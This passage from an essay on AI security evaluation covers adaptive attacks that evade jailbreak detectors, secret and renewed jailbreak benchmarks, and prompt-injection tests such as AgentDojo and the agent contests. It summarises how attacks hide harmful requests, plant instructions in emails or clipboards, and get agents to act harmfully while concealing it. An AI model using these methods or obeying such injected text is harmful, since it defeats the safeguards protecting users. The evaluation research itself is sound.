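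Their first approach weakened the model's tendency to refuse but ignored the detector, and at best about 6 percent of the prompts it produced succeeded. A tester who stopped there could have reported that JBShield withstood an adaptive attack. Their final version also hid the signal for harmful content, one of the two signals JBShield needs to flag a prompt. The success rate rose to 53.4 percent against the detector alone and 30.7 percent with JBShield's mitigation step included. These rates exclude 12 of the 100 requests, for which the attack produced no candidate prompt. Of all 100, the attack succeeded on about 47 against the detector alone and 27 with mitigation.

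Changing the number of examples used to calibrate JBShield didn't fix the weakness. The attack success rate against the detector stayed between 44 and 64 percent. The experiments refute the figure of zero for the one model they cover, but they don't show how JBShield would do on the other four.

Derya and Sunar then proposed a replacement, which detected every prompt from their attack on JBShield. The strongest attack they designed against the replacement succeeded on 7 percent of requests. This result calls for the same caution as JBShield's original zero, because the defense's designers again chose the attack. They limited each search to 600 steps, and the average search used 514, so a higher limit might have produced more successes. The replacement also detected fewer prompts from PAIR, an older general-purpose jailbreak method, than JBShield did (58 percent versus 77 percent).

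### The intrusion-detection datasets

Computer security has an older example of a shared test that stayed in use after it stopped being useful. In 1998, DARPA paid MIT's Lincoln Laboratory to compare intrusion detection systems, which monitor network traffic and raise an alarm when it looks like an attack. Lippmann, Fried and colleagues (2000) explain in *Evaluating Intrusion Detection Systems* that they modeled the evaluation on DARPA's speech recognition tests.

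The organizers of one intrusion detection evaluation simulated the network of a small Air Force base, with programs acting as secretaries, programmers and managers, and launched more than 300 attacks of 38 types against it. Six research groups received seven weeks of recorded traffic with the attacks labeled, then two weeks without labels. Some types of attack appeared only in the final two weeks. At a rate of 10 false alarms per day, the best systems detected 63 to 93 percent of the attacks of familiar types, but missed roughly half of the new attacks in two important categories. The evaluation therefore measured how much results on old attacks can overstate a system's ability to detect new ones, and the organizers concluded that research should concentrate on detecting new attacks.

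A second evaluation followed in 1999, and in 2000 John McHugh published a detailed critique, *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems*. His main objection was that nobody had shown that the simulated traffic would trigger false alarms as often as real traffic. On the four days he checked, the simulated network carried between 9 and 51 kilobits per second, while a university building with about 100 workstations averaged 500.

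False alarms matter because real intrusions are rare. In McHugh's example, a system makes a million decisions, of which 20 concern real intrusions. Even if it detects all 20, a false alarm rate of 0.1 percent, DARPA's goal, would produce about 1,000 false alarms. A small error in measuring that rate could change whether the system appears usable.

The mix of attacks was also unrealistic. Scans for weak points were by far the most common hostile activity on real networks, but the test had roughly as many attacks of other kinds. Most of the attacks targeted three machines, so a team could have raised its score by watching only those, though McHugh didn't accuse anyone of doing this.

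McHugh also reported that the data were the only substantial basis for repeatable comparisons and that several researchers attributed much of their progress to them. Others complained that a third to a half of their effort went into work for the evaluation that brought them little or no benefit. McHugh thought the field was making relatively little progress at the time.

The 1998 data became even more popular as KDD Cup 99, a version processed for a data mining contest. In 2003, Mahoney and Chan found a flaw in the original recordings. Every internet packet carries a counter that limits how many network devices may pass it on. Brugger (2007) recounts in *KDD Cup '99 dataset (Network Intrusion) considered harmful* that this counter was 126 or 253 in all the malicious packets and 127 or 254 in almost all the others. A program could therefore separate the two by reading only the counter, which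 had nothing to do with the attacks.

Brugger reports that most network security researchers then stopped trusting the data, and that several would reject a paper that relied only on them. Data mining researchers kept using them. *Application of Data Mining to Network Intrusion Detection* (2010), for example, "strongly" discourages further use of the dataset but uses it anyway, because its authors needed a baseline for comparing their work with other people's. *Benchmarking datasets for Anomaly-based Network Intrusion Detection* (2018) likewise says that the inertia of earlier research makes authors reluctant to start again with other data.

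Researchers were slow to abandon KDD99. *A review of KDD99 dataset usage in intrusion detection and machine learning* (2016) covers 149 journal articles from 2010 to 2015 that used the dataset. According to *A Review of the Duality of Adversarial Learning in Network Intrusion* (2024), 66 percent of 39 studies from 2017 to 2020 used either KDD99 or NSL-KDD, a version without the duplicate records. In late 2025, *Temporal Analysis Framework for Intrusion Detection Systems* still listed NSL-KDD among the three most common datasets in the research it reviewed.

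Researchers in at least one part of the field have mostly moved on from NSL-KDD. *Few-Shot Learning for Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), which reviews systems that learn from a handful of examples, found one use of NSL-KDD and eleven of a dataset from 2017. *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025) lists duplicated packets and labeling errors among the newer dataset's faults, though other researchers have released corrected versions. The 2026 review also found many datasets that only one study had used, so many results could not be compared with any other study's.

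The precedent supports two criticisms of fixed tests. The first is that they go out of date, as the 1998 attacks did and any fixed set will. The second is that they can be flawed from the start, and updating the attacks alone would not have removed the faulty counter or the unvalidated traffic. Both problems lasted longer because authors wanted comparable results, so each new paper that used the data gave the next author another reason to use them, even after critics had shown what was wrong.

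### What a pass is worth

Defenders of fixed tests can reply that people misread a pass in these cases, and that failures are still informative. If an old attack defeats a new defense, the defense is weak, and finding this out takes very little effort.

A simple calculation supports the reply. Suppose a share r of new defenses is truly robust, and the test exposes a share d of the weak ones. If every robust defense passes, the share of passing defenses that are robust is

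r / [r + (1 − r)(1 − d)].

Suppose 10 of 100 defenses are robust. A new test that exposes 70 percent of the weak ones lets 27 weak defenses pass along with the 10 robust ones, so 27 percent of the 37 that pass are robust. If the test later exposes only 20 percent, 72 weak defenses pass, and the robust share falls to 12 percent, barely above the original 10. Failing the test still proves that a defense is weak, but fewer weak defenses fail, and passing is almost no evidence of robustness.

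In the AgentDojo results for a Llama model, the ready-made attack succeeded 35 percent of the time both with PromptGuard and without a defense. This comparison was enough to show that PromptGuard gave no measurable protection against this attack, without a search of up to 800 queries. On GPT-5 Mini, the same attack failed with or without a defense, so it could not show whether a defense worked. A ready-made attack can therefore expose a weak defense only while it still works on an undefended system, which testers can check by running it there first.

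The reply is less convincing as a description of how people use the scores. Some interpret them carefully. Croce and Hein called AutoAttack a minimal test, and FAR.AI described its leaderboard results as a floor. But JBShield's designers used low success rates on nine attacks to support a claim about new ones. *STShield* (2025), which proposes another jailbreak detector, reports that the detector cut one attack's success rate from 98 percent to zero but another's only from 28 to 22 percent. It cites these results as a sign of the detector's potential as a "reliable and advanced solution" against adaptive jailbreaks. The attacks it names include PAIR and similar methods, which adjust their prompts to a model's replies but were not designed around this detector.

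Developers also rely on fixed sets of known attack prompts, and Nasr and colleagues cite documentation from Meta and xAI among their examples. Sponsors may also want a single number for comparing systems. McHugh recalled that DARPA clearly did, although Lincoln Laboratory's researchers played down their overall detection rate.

When only a low attack success rate is published, readers can therefore be expected to mistake a pass for evidence of security, even if the test's designers never claimed that it measured security. Publishing the date of the attacks and their success rate on the undefended model alongside that number would make the mistake harder to make. A reader who saw that an attack from 2024 had a success rate of zero both with and without the defense would have no reason to credit the defense.

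## Secret and regularly renewed tests

Publishing the date of a test's attacks lets readers see that the test is old, but it doesn't update the attacks or stop developers from training on them. An organizer can address both problems by keeping the procedure the same while hiding the prompts and replacing them from time to time. Similarly, students taking a school exam know the syllabus and the marking rules but not the questions. Every model in an edition still takes the same test, so scores within that edition remain comparable.

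### The MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark

One example is the Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0, which the industry consortium MLCommons released in October 2026. Maple and colleagues started from about 12,000 practice prompts that MLCommons had already published. They ran these on twelve models, kept the prompts that drew an unsafe reply from at least two, and favored those that most models handled safely. Two reviewers then chose 24 prompts for each of eleven types of harm, 264 in all. Most models refuse these requests when they are made plainly, but some can be led to fulfill them, so an attack has room to increase the number of unsafe replies.

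Eight open models received each request in its plain form and again after rewriting by known jailbreak methods. The main measure is the Resilience Gap:

Resilience Gap = share of safe replies without an attack − share of safe replies under attack.

A model that replies safely to 95 percent of plain requests and 80 percent of rewritten ones has a gap of 15 percentage points. Pairing plain and rewritten requests separates the effect of the attacks from the model's tendency to give unsafe replies without an attack.

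Across the eight models, unsafe replies rose from 11.08 to 18.65 percent under attack, a gap of 7.57 points. The gap averaged about 21 points for the three smaller models, with at most 31 billion parameters, which implies an average slightly below zero for the five larger ones. Three of those five (Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6) were safer under attack. Maple and colleagues can't yet tell whether these three learned to refuse whatever looks like a jailbreak, whether they failed to understand the rewritten requests, or whether the judge failed to understand their replies.

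The gap also averages over attacks, which hides how much the methods differ. Role-play and templates produced unsafe replies 35.7 percent of the time, while encodings and small changes to the wording did so 12 to 15 percent of the time. A real attacker would choose the more effective methods. The rate for role-play and templates is about 25 points above the overall rate for plain requests, a gap more than three times the published average. Maple and colleagues report the results for each type of attack only as an average over all the models, so readers can't work out the worst case for any one model.

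The judge is another source of uncertainty. On 859 replies that people had labeled, it missed 16.4 percent of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 37.9 percent of the safe ones. With those error rates, it would flag at least 37.9 percent of any model's replies, yet it flagged only 18.65 percent under attack. Its false-alarm rate must therefore be lower on the benchmark than on the labeled sample, perhaps because the sample contained more difficult cases. Readers can't use the published error rates to correct the scores, and they can't rule out that part of the gap comes from extra false alarms on replies to rewritten requests.

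Maple and colleagues warn against treating the unsafe-reply rates as precise. They trust the benchmark's grades more, because each grade compares a model's rate with a reference model's, and errors common to both partly cancel. They acknowledge that the errors may differ between models.

### What secrecy protects

Maple and colleagues withhold the names of the attacks, the rewritten prompts, the code, and the judge's models and instructions. They want to prevent misuse, since a published jailbreak may keep working on open models that nobody can patch centrally. They also want to keep developers from tuning their models to the prompts or the judge.

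Secrecy also limited which models Maple and colleagues could test. Testing a company's closed model usually means sending the company the prompts, which it could store. The researchers left closed models out of this edition partly for that reason and partly because some companies' terms may forbid such tests.

Secrecy gives the test only limited protection. The 264 plain requests come from a public collection, although MLCommons plans to use its private one in future. The attacks all come from published research, practitioners' reports and community submissions, so developers can train on the same methods without seeing the test. Keeping the list of attacks secret does prevent a model from memorizing the exact prompts. But each attack is a single text message that can't change in response to the model's reply, so the test doesn't show how the model would do against an attacker who reads each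 refusal and tries again, as in the search attack by Nasr and colleagues.

### Three ways to renew a test

Secret prompts also become less useful over time, because models improve and prompts can leak. MLCommons (2026) plans to replace prompts in AILuminate, its general safety benchmark, when their statistics deteriorate instead of on fixed dates. For example, a prompt that every model now handles safely no longer helps to tell the models apart. The organizers replace it with a reserve prompt and check that the collection still covers every type of harm and a range of difficulty. They also record who wrote each prompt, when and why.

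Writing good prompts by hand is slow. Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak Distillation*, automate most of the work with a method called JBDistill. They take 200 harmful requests from HarmBench and run existing jailbreak programs against four small open models to produce a large pool of attack prompts. They keep the 500 prompts that succeed against the largest number of these four models, and give the same 500 to every model they test.

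On ten other models, the selected prompts succeeded 81.8 percent of the time on average, compared with 53.1 percent for a random selection from the same pool. But stronger prompts don't always make a better test, because scores bunch together when most prompts defeat most models. Choosing the best prompts for each request in turn lowered the average success rate to 73.3 percent, but raised the share of model pairs with clearly different scores from 71 to 84 percent.

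JBDistill tested whether a renewed test would give the same ranking by building a second one without any of the first one's prompts. The two rankings of ten models had a Kendall correlation of 0.822, which means that 4 of the 45 pairs changed order. This shows that fresh prompts of the same kind preserve most of the ranking. Because both tests drew on the same requests, attack programs and development models, it doesn't show whether new kinds of attack would do so too.

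This kind of renewal also doesn't make a test adaptive. The prompts succeeded only 7 percent of the time against a Llama model trained with Circuit Breakers, the most robust model in the comparison. Nasr and colleagues later reported that an attack trained on Circuit Breakers succeeded against it 100 percent of the time. Zhang and colleagues say their method doesn't replace testing by people or programs that search for new weaknesses.

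In *MobileJailBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), the attacks also change within an edition. The benchmark has 520 tasks across 28 apps for AI agents that operate a simulated phone. Each harmful task has a fixed goal and an automatic check of whether the phone ended up in the forbidden state. The attacker hides the request among ordinary errands if the agent refuses, and adds directions if the agent tries but gets lost. If the attack still fails, the attacker moves the harmful part of the request to somewhere the agent will come across it, such as the clipboard, and repeatedly rewrites the opening of the instruction. The attacker keeps only the rewrites that bring the agent closer to the goal, and stops when the attack succeeds or reaches the attempt limit.

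Across ten models, this raised the average share of tasks on which an attack succeeded from 69.6 to 85.9 percent. Some of the increase comes from extra attempts, since the lower figure is based on only two per task. In a separate comparison of attack methods on one Qwen model, the evolving attack succeeded on every task, while the next-best method succeeded on 94.3 percent.

Between editions, an AI agent studies these failures and writes new tasks that exploit the same weaknesses. The new tasks must pass several checks, including a demonstration that an agent can carry them out on the simulated phone. They then join the old tasks, and the combined set stays frozen until the next edition. Anyone can still compare two models on the frozen tasks, although the attacks on each model will differ.

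A test built from one model's failures may be unfair to that model. On 50 new tasks, attacks succeeded 96 percent of the time on the first run against the Qwen model, and 36 to 82 percent against the nine others. The Qwen model was also the most vulnerable to attacks with hidden instructions before these tasks were added, so the difference may be real. Drawing new tasks from the failures of several models would reduce the doubt about whether it is.

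### A stable core and a live part

Abdelnabi and colleagues argue that a security benchmark should work like a consumer price index. Statisticians measure inflation with a basket of goods, which they update as people's purchases change. A basket from 1990 would accurately track the price of camera film but omit mobile data.

They discuss tests of agents that do security work, such as finding flaws in software, but jailbreak tests have the same problem. One example they draw on is the fuzzing competition, in which programs search software for bugs and organizers set new challenges every few months. They also suggest generating tasks automatically from databases of newly disclosed flaws. A more radical option is testing systems in current use, as companies do when they pay outsiders to report bugs. This keeps the test up to date, but it could damage the systems, and nobody can repeat the test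 once they change.

As a compromise, they propose a stable core of tasks for comparisons over time and a live set that follows recent threats. A jailbreak benchmark could, for instance, keep 200 prompts in every edition and replace another 100 each time. If a developer's models improve on the core but not on the live set, the developer may have trained on the core, or attackers may have found methods that the training doesn't cover. In both cases, the core scores alone would make the models look more robust than they are. The core also ages like any other fixed test, so a trend in its scores increasingly reflects resistance to old attacks.

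### Linking one edition to the next

Renewing a test without linking its editions can produce misleading trends. MLCommons reported an average drop in safety of 19.81 points across 39 text models in the October 2025 edition of its jailbreak benchmark, v0.5. A year later the figure was 7.57. Maple and colleagues warn against concluding that models had become much harder to jailbreak, because the models, requests, attacks and judge had all changed. The smaller models in v1.0 had a gap of about 21 points, close to the v0.5 average.

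Statisticians can link two baskets of goods by pricing both in the same month. Benchmark organizers can similarly link two editions of a benchmark by running unchanged reference models on both. Suppose the attack success rates are as follows:

| | Old edition | New edition | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference models, unchanged | 20% | 28% | +8 points |
| A company's system, old version then new version | 10% | 22% | +12 points |

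The reference models didn't change, so the 8 extra points must come from the new edition. If the new edition is also 8 points harder for the company's system, only 12 − 8 = 4 points reflect a decline in the system itself.

The calculation assumes that the change in difficulty adds the same number of points to every model's score, which is doubtful when the models start from different levels. A rise from 20 to 28 percent multiplies the odds of a successful attack by about 1.56. If the new edition multiplied the odds by the same factor for the company's system, an unchanged system would go from 10 to 14.7 percent, and the decline would be 7.3 points instead of 4.

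Item response theory, which exam designers use to compare candidates who answered different questions, uses odds in this way. In its simplest form, the log-odds that a model withstands a prompt equal the model's robustness minus the prompt's difficulty. If the formula holds, an organizer can estimate both from any results in which the editions share some models or prompts. MLCommons plans to base its prompt statistics on this theory.

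Some evidence supports using a single measure of robustness. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Koyejo 2026) analyzes 1.9 million replies from 61 model configurations in ten languages. Models' safety varied mainly along one dimension, so a model that refused one type of harmful request tended to refuse others. But some prompts were unusually effective in particular languages, and 22 of the configurations were more vulnerable in English, although safety training is generally thought to work worst in languages with little training data. An edition with more prompts in those languages could therefore be harder for some models and easier for others, and no single adjustment would be right for both.

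In the MLCommons results, the same attacks raised the unsafe-reply rate by about 21 points for the smaller models and hardly at all, on average, for the larger ones. If an organizer added attacks like these to a new edition and used only small reference models, the adjustment could make a large model appear to have improved by around 20 points when it hadn't. Reference models should therefore resemble the systems they help to compare, and the organizer shouldn't have used them to develop the new attacks.

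The best reference for a new version of a system is the old version. If the organizer can run both on the new edition, the difference between their scores needs no adjustment. This is easy with open models, but a company may have withdrawn or altered the old version of a closed one. In a related comparison, the organizers of MLPerf, a benchmark for the speed of machine learning systems, looked at results on the same system in two editions and found large gains even after allowing for changed rules.

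Linking can't remove random error. With one reply to each of 264 prompts and a success rate near 20 percent, each score has a standard error of about 2.5 points. The difference between two versions tested on separate editions then has a standard error of about 3.5 points, even if the organizer knows exactly how much the difficulty changed. A decline of 4 points on a test of that size could easily be due to chance.

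### Checking a test that nobody can see

Secrecy makes an organizer's mistakes harder to find. DEEPSEC's code was public, so Carlini could show that it was faulty. Outsiders had the recordings in DARPA's intrusion data, so they could find the telltale packet counter. In the MLCommons benchmark, one of the attacks used a Qwen model to write prompts. That model was also among the eight under test, which may have made it look less robust than it is. Outsiders could not have discovered this, but Maple and colleagues noticed it after running the test, disclosed it, and calculated that leaving out the attack would not change the model's grade.

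Readers also have to trust the organizer's motives. Two of the eight models come from Google, and the paper's authors include a researcher at Google DeepMind. Nothing suggests that this affected the results, but readers could check for themselves if the test were open. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* concentrates responsibility further, since the company's researchers write the private tests, run them and publish the scores.

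Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, propose keeping a benchmark's content, including the questions and answers, private. They would make its design public, meaning the account of what the test should measure and the evidence that it does so. They point to the SAT, the American college admissions test, whose owner guards the questions but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades. The US standards institute NIST similarly tests face recognition on photographs it doesn't release.

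Maple and colleagues follow much of this advice by publishing their scoring rules, their selection procedure and the judge's error rates. A public design lets readers object to what a test measures. It's less useful for finding a faulty prompt or a bug in an attack, because the prompts and attacks are kept secret.

For those, Maple and colleagues propose controlled access. MLCommons keeps the attacks, replies, human labels and scores, and will show them to authorized auditors and trusted researchers under conditions that prevent further release. This could work well if the auditors are independent, can rerun part of the test and may publish what they find. So far, access has included a review of the attack code by one of MLCommons' own member organizations, which is better than no review but isn't independent.

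Even with good auditors, prompts can leak during testing. Truong and colleagues note that this is a bigger problem for AI than for school exams, because a company can record every question its model receives. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a technical remedy that Google tried with MLCommons, Singapore's AI Safety Institute and others. The model runs on the prompts inside a protected computing environment, where cryptographic checks assure both sides that Google can't read the prompts and the testers can't copy the model. According to OpenMined, which supplied software for the pilot, the prompts came from unpublished sets belonging to MLCommons and the Singapore institute.

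If this becomes routine, organizers will no longer have to exclude closed models to protect their prompts. But it won't help outsiders assess whether the prompts are good or the judge is accurate, so auditors will still be necessary.

Renewing the tests offers another partial remedy. Once an organizer retires a set of prompts, it could publish them with the models' replies and the judge's verdicts. Outsiders could then check the old scores and find errors, though one edition late. Publication could also enable misuse, because a retired jailbreak may still work on models that people have already downloaded. For the most dangerous requests, controlled access may have to be permanent. For a prompt that asks for a defamatory article or the text of a copyrighted song, a delay of a year or two seems a small drawback if anyone can then check the result.

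## Common tasks with attackers free to adapt

New prompts keep a test current, but most renewed tests still use attacks prepared in advance on every model. Another kind of hybrid evaluation fixes the task, rules and scoring but lets attackers design new attacks for each defense. Every attack must meet the same conditions to count, but the quality of the attacks can vary between defenses.

### RobustBench's two columns

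RobustBench lists each classifier's accuracy under AutoAttack in one column and the lowest accuracy recorded under any attack in the next. Anyone can submit a result for the second column, and Croce and colleagues run extra attacks themselves when AutoAttack issues a warning. RobustBench's software description calls the two kinds of attack complementary and says the best known accuracy is the figure of interest.

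The columns differ in 16 cases for CIFAR-10, and in 11 of those the difference is at most 0.13 points. The other five differences range from 0.4 to 11 points, and all involve models that add an unusual component or combine several networks. The second column therefore matters most for new kinds of defense.

One of the five adds a component based on differential equations to the network that held the record in March 2021. The original network's best known accuracy is 66.56 percent. The modified network scored 71.28 percent under AutoAttack, an apparent gain of almost 5 points. But when testers also used altered images computed against the original network, the modified network's accuracy fell to 64.20 percent, below the original's.

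Readers can use the AutoAttack column to compare two models under equal treatment, and the best known column to find an upper bound on a model's robustness. Comparing two models by their best known figures is riskier. Suppose two classifiers both score 70 percent under AutoAttack and both have a true robust accuracy of 62 percent. If an expert spends a month attacking one and lowers its figure to 63 percent, the other will look 7 points better only because nobody examined it as closely. A record of failed attacks and the time spent on each would help readers recognize such cases, but the table doesn't include one.

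### AgentDojo

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to prompt injection. It has four simulated settings in which an AI agent uses tools such as email, a calendar or a bank account. Each security test case pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal from the same setting.

| Setting | User tasks | Attacker goals | Security test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 40 | 6 | 240 |
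| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

In one case, the user asks how many appointments they have that day, and the attacker wants the agent to email out a security code. After the agent finishes, a program inspects the simulated accounts to see whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it sent the code. Debenedetti and colleagues did not use a language model as the judge because an injection that works on the agent might also work on the judge.

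A researcher adds an attack by writing a function that takes the attacker's goal and returns a text for each place the attacker controls. A researcher adds a defense by supplying a new agent or inserting a component, such as a filter, into an existing one. The tasks and checks stay the same, so anyone can run a new attack on an old defense. If a researcher runs several attacks, the defense fails a test case when any of them succeeds.

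The first results showed how much the choice of attack matters. Against GPT-4o, the best single wording succeeded in 48 percent of cases, and choosing the best of four wordings for each case added about 10 points. A simple defense, which makes the agent choose its tools before reading any outside data, reduced the success rate to 7.5 percent. With this defense, an agent that only needs to read emails can't send any. The shared tasks also showed that the defense can't help in 17 percent of the test cases, because the tools the user needs are enough for the attack.

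Debenedetti and colleagues also tested Prompt Sandwiching, the defense that repeats the user's request, and predicted that it would fail against adaptive attacks. It later failed against Nasr and colleagues' search. But AgentDojo doesn't require anyone to run such a search, and many researchers have used only the ready-made attacks. An AgentDojo score therefore means little unless the researchers say which attack they ran.

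AgentDojo has grown since 2024. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts more than 900 pairs of tasks and goals, so researchers comparing scores need to know which version each team used. *StepGuard* (2026) still uses AgentDojo but adds AgentDyn, a newer benchmark in which some third-party instructions are helpful, so a defense that ignores every instruction in outside data would do badly on it.

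### Early contests

The machine learning conference NeurIPS held a contest in 2017 in which some teams submitted attack programs and others submitted defended image classifiers. The organizers ran the programs against the classifiers, but the attackers could not inspect the defenses. A team from Tsinghua University won the defense track with a method that cleaned each image before classifying it. In 2018, Anish Athalye and Nicholas Carlini attacked the method with full knowledge of how it worked and reduced its accuracy to zero.

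The 2018 contest gave attackers more information by letting their programs query the models. But both contests had fixed deadlines, so, as Croce and colleagues point out, they could identify only the defenses that were best at the time. An attack invented a month later had no effect on the result.

Also in 2018, Tom Brown and colleagues proposed the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples challenge, which dropped the limit on how far an attacker may change an image. Attackers could submit any picture that people agreed clearly showed a bird or a bicycle. The classifier could decline to answer, but one confident mistake counted as a defeat. These attackers were much closer to the ones Gilmer and colleagues had in mind. However, the one-mistake rule is a crude measure of progress because it doesn't distinguish a classifier with one remaining mistake from one with thousands.

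The challenge had a warm-up phase with known attacks. Croce and colleagues note that its organizers discussed restricting entries in this phase much as RobustBench does, and described a trivial defense that would defeat gradient attacks and some black-box ones. Someone who could read the code of such a defense would probably find a way around it quickly, so there is less need to exclude whole types of defense when attackers are free to adapt.

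*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest against a simulated email assistant. Contestants sent it emails with hidden instructions meant to make it send a message its user had not asked for. They faced several defenses, alone and in combination, and could revise their attacks after each attempt. The 839 participants produced about 208,000 different submissions, which the organizers published. Other researchers can test new defenses on these emails, but the attacks are then fixed, because the contestants can't adapt them to the new defense.

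### The agent contests of 2025 and 2026

Gray Swan ran a much larger contest in March and April 2025, sponsored by the UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts to get agents based on 22 models to break their rules in 44 simulated jobs. The prizes totaled $171,800. The organizers hid the models' names. An automated judge ruled on each submission first, and contestants could appeal to human experts.

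More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed at least once in every scenario, so the organizers had to rank the models by the share of attempts that succeeded. They also selected 4,700 successful attacks for a private leaderboard, which they plan to update through later contests.

In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report on a later contest with 464 participants, 13 models and $40,000 in prizes. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took a harmful action and did not reveal it in its final reply. A program checked the action, and a language model judged the reply. Success rates ranged from 0.5 percent of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attackers succeeded against Opus in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted toward the final results, and against Gemini in all 37.

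The success rate depends on whether it is measured per attempt or per submission. Contestants made 271,588 attempts, submitted 67,634 of them for judging, and succeeded with 8,648, which is 3.2 percent of attempts but 12.8 percent of submissions. A contestant who tries many variations before submitting one lowers the per-attempt rate, which makes the model look safer.

The results also depended on a few people. One contestant supplied all 63 attacks in the most widely effective family, which worked on nine models and in 21 scenarios. Without this person, several models might have looked safer. Dziemian and colleagues still think the ranking mostly reflects the models, because most models faced a similar number of attackers (130 to 160) and that number had no clear relation to success rates.

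After the contest, they reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. Opus remained the most robust, with 2.5 percent of the attacks succeeding. But Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had been the least robust by a wide margin, now did better than Alibaba's Qwen3 VL: 45 percent of the attacks succeeded against Gemini and 53 percent against Qwen.

The set's composition explains part of the change. Only 44 of its attacks had broken Opus, and these succeeded between 44 and 81 percent of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had broken Qwen worked on Opus. A set mostly of attacks on weaker models can therefore make a strong model look safer than it would against people trying to break it.

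Replaying old attacks also favors models that weren't in the contest. Gemini 3 Pro failed on 16 percent of the set, compared with 45 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. However, the set included attacks that contestants had developed against Gemini 2.5 Pro but none developed against Gemini 3 Pro. Only a new contest could show how much of that improvement would remain once attackers adapted to Gemini 3 Pro. Dziemian and colleagues plan to hold one every quarter, with new scenarios and the latest models.

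### How AES and SHA-3 were chosen

Cryptographers have used open contests to choose standards on which much of the world relies. In 1997, the US standards institute NIST announced a search for a cipher to replace DES, whose short keys had become vulnerable to brute-force guessing. It published the requirements in advance, including the key lengths, and said it would judge security, cost and design features. Fifteen candidates with fully public designs entered in 1998. Cryptographers, including the designers of rival candidates, then spent two years trying to break them. NIST chose five finalists in 1999 and selected the Belgian cipher Rijndael as the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) in 2000.

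NIST chose SHA-3, a standard hash function, in a similar way. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. Teams submitted 64 designs in 2008, and NIST selected one, Keccak, in 2012.

No fixed attack decided either contest. NIST ran standard statistical tests on the AES candidates, but these could reveal only crude faults, so passing them was no reason to trust a cipher. Attacks designed for each candidate provided stronger evidence.

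Cryptographers could also measure how close an attack had come to success. A cipher repeats a scrambling step over several rounds, and an attack that fails on the full cipher may work on a version with fewer rounds. By 2000, published attacks worked on up to 7 of the 10 rounds that Rijndael uses with its shortest key. Serpent, another finalist, had a larger safety margin but was slower in software. NIST could therefore weigh security against speed, although the security estimates for each cipher came from different attacks.

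This precedent is good evidence that researchers can compare defenses without using the same attack on each one. However, the AES candidates all had to do the same job under the same published rules, and their designs stayed public and stable long enough for people to study them, so the precedent also supports keeping those conditions fixed.

Robustness research lacks several of the conditions that made this work in cryptography. Cryptographers largely agree on what counts as breaking a cipher, such as finding a method faster than trying every key, while judges of jailbreaks often disagree about whether a reply is harmful. Some cryptographic candidates also survived years of attack, whereas contestants in 2025 broke all 22 models within a month. Nasr and colleagues add that a defense that can be broken in a day on a cluster of ordinary processors doesn't offer the computational difficulty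 that cryptography relies on.

Time and access are also problems. The AES selection took more than three years, but AI companies replace their models within months and often keep the parameters secret. Unlike a cipher, which has one narrow job, a language model has to be useful for many tasks, and its developers can make it harder to attack by making it refuse more.

A contest on a smaller problem could avoid some of these difficulties. Organizers could choose an open model and a goal that a program can check, like the purple task, and require entrants to publish their defenses and leave them unchanged for a year so that attackers have a stable target. Attackers might break every entry, but they could still compare how much work each one took.

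### AI agents as attackers

Contests take months to organize and need willing entrants. If an AI agent could design the attacks, testers could run it on every new defense. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measures whether agents can do this, using 75 implementations of image defenses, 51 from the code of published research and 24 from a course that rewrites known defenses as clear exercises.

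Researchers selected 211 varied defenses with public code from 612,495 papers, but got the defenses from only 46 papers to run. Most failures came from outdated software or missing instructions.

The agent receives the defense's code and 1,000 images, and must return the images altered within the usual limits. A program then measures the defense's accuracy on the altered images. The agent succeeds if this accuracy is less than half the accuracy on the original images. The agent may use any method to reach this fixed goal.

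The agent that broke the most published defenses, based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, broke 11 of the 51 and 13 of the 24 exercises. An agent based on the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 exercises but only about an eighth of the published defenses. Success on the tidy code of the exercises was therefore a poor predictor of success on real research code.

Most failures happened before the agent had begun to attack. The 3.7 agent worked in four stages, and the number of published defenses it got through fell at each one:

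- It ran the defense correctly in 31 cases.
- It computed gradients through the defense in 22.
- It found a useful direction with a single gradient step in 13.
- It completed an attack with many steps in 11.

No agent broke any of the 16 defenses written in an early version of the TensorFlow library, because the agents kept calling functions missing from that version. A benchmark could avoid much of this trouble by requiring working, documented code, as RobustBench does when it collects models in a common format.

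If these agents had been the standard test in 2025, they would have made the published defenses look far more robust than they were. Average accuracy on those defenses was still 63.5 percent after the best agent's attacks, compared with 85.8 percent without an attack. Much of that apparent robustness was due to the agent's difficulties with the code.

These figures come from early 2025 models, and AI agents have improved greatly since then, as the attack algorithms in *Claudini* show. *AutoRISE* (2026) uses a similar method for jailbreaks. An agent rewrites the program that generates attacks, while a separate program that it can't change runs them for a fixed time and scores them with three judges.

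### Is tailored testing now cheap enough?

The agents in *AutoAdvExBench* cost $0.51 to $3.74 per defense to run. At the higher price, testing all 98 defended models in RobustBench's CIFAR-10 ranking would cost less than $400, excluding the cost of the computer. RobustML, by contrast, depended on experts volunteering their time. For image classifiers, money is probably no longer the main obstacle to running a tailored attack on every entry.

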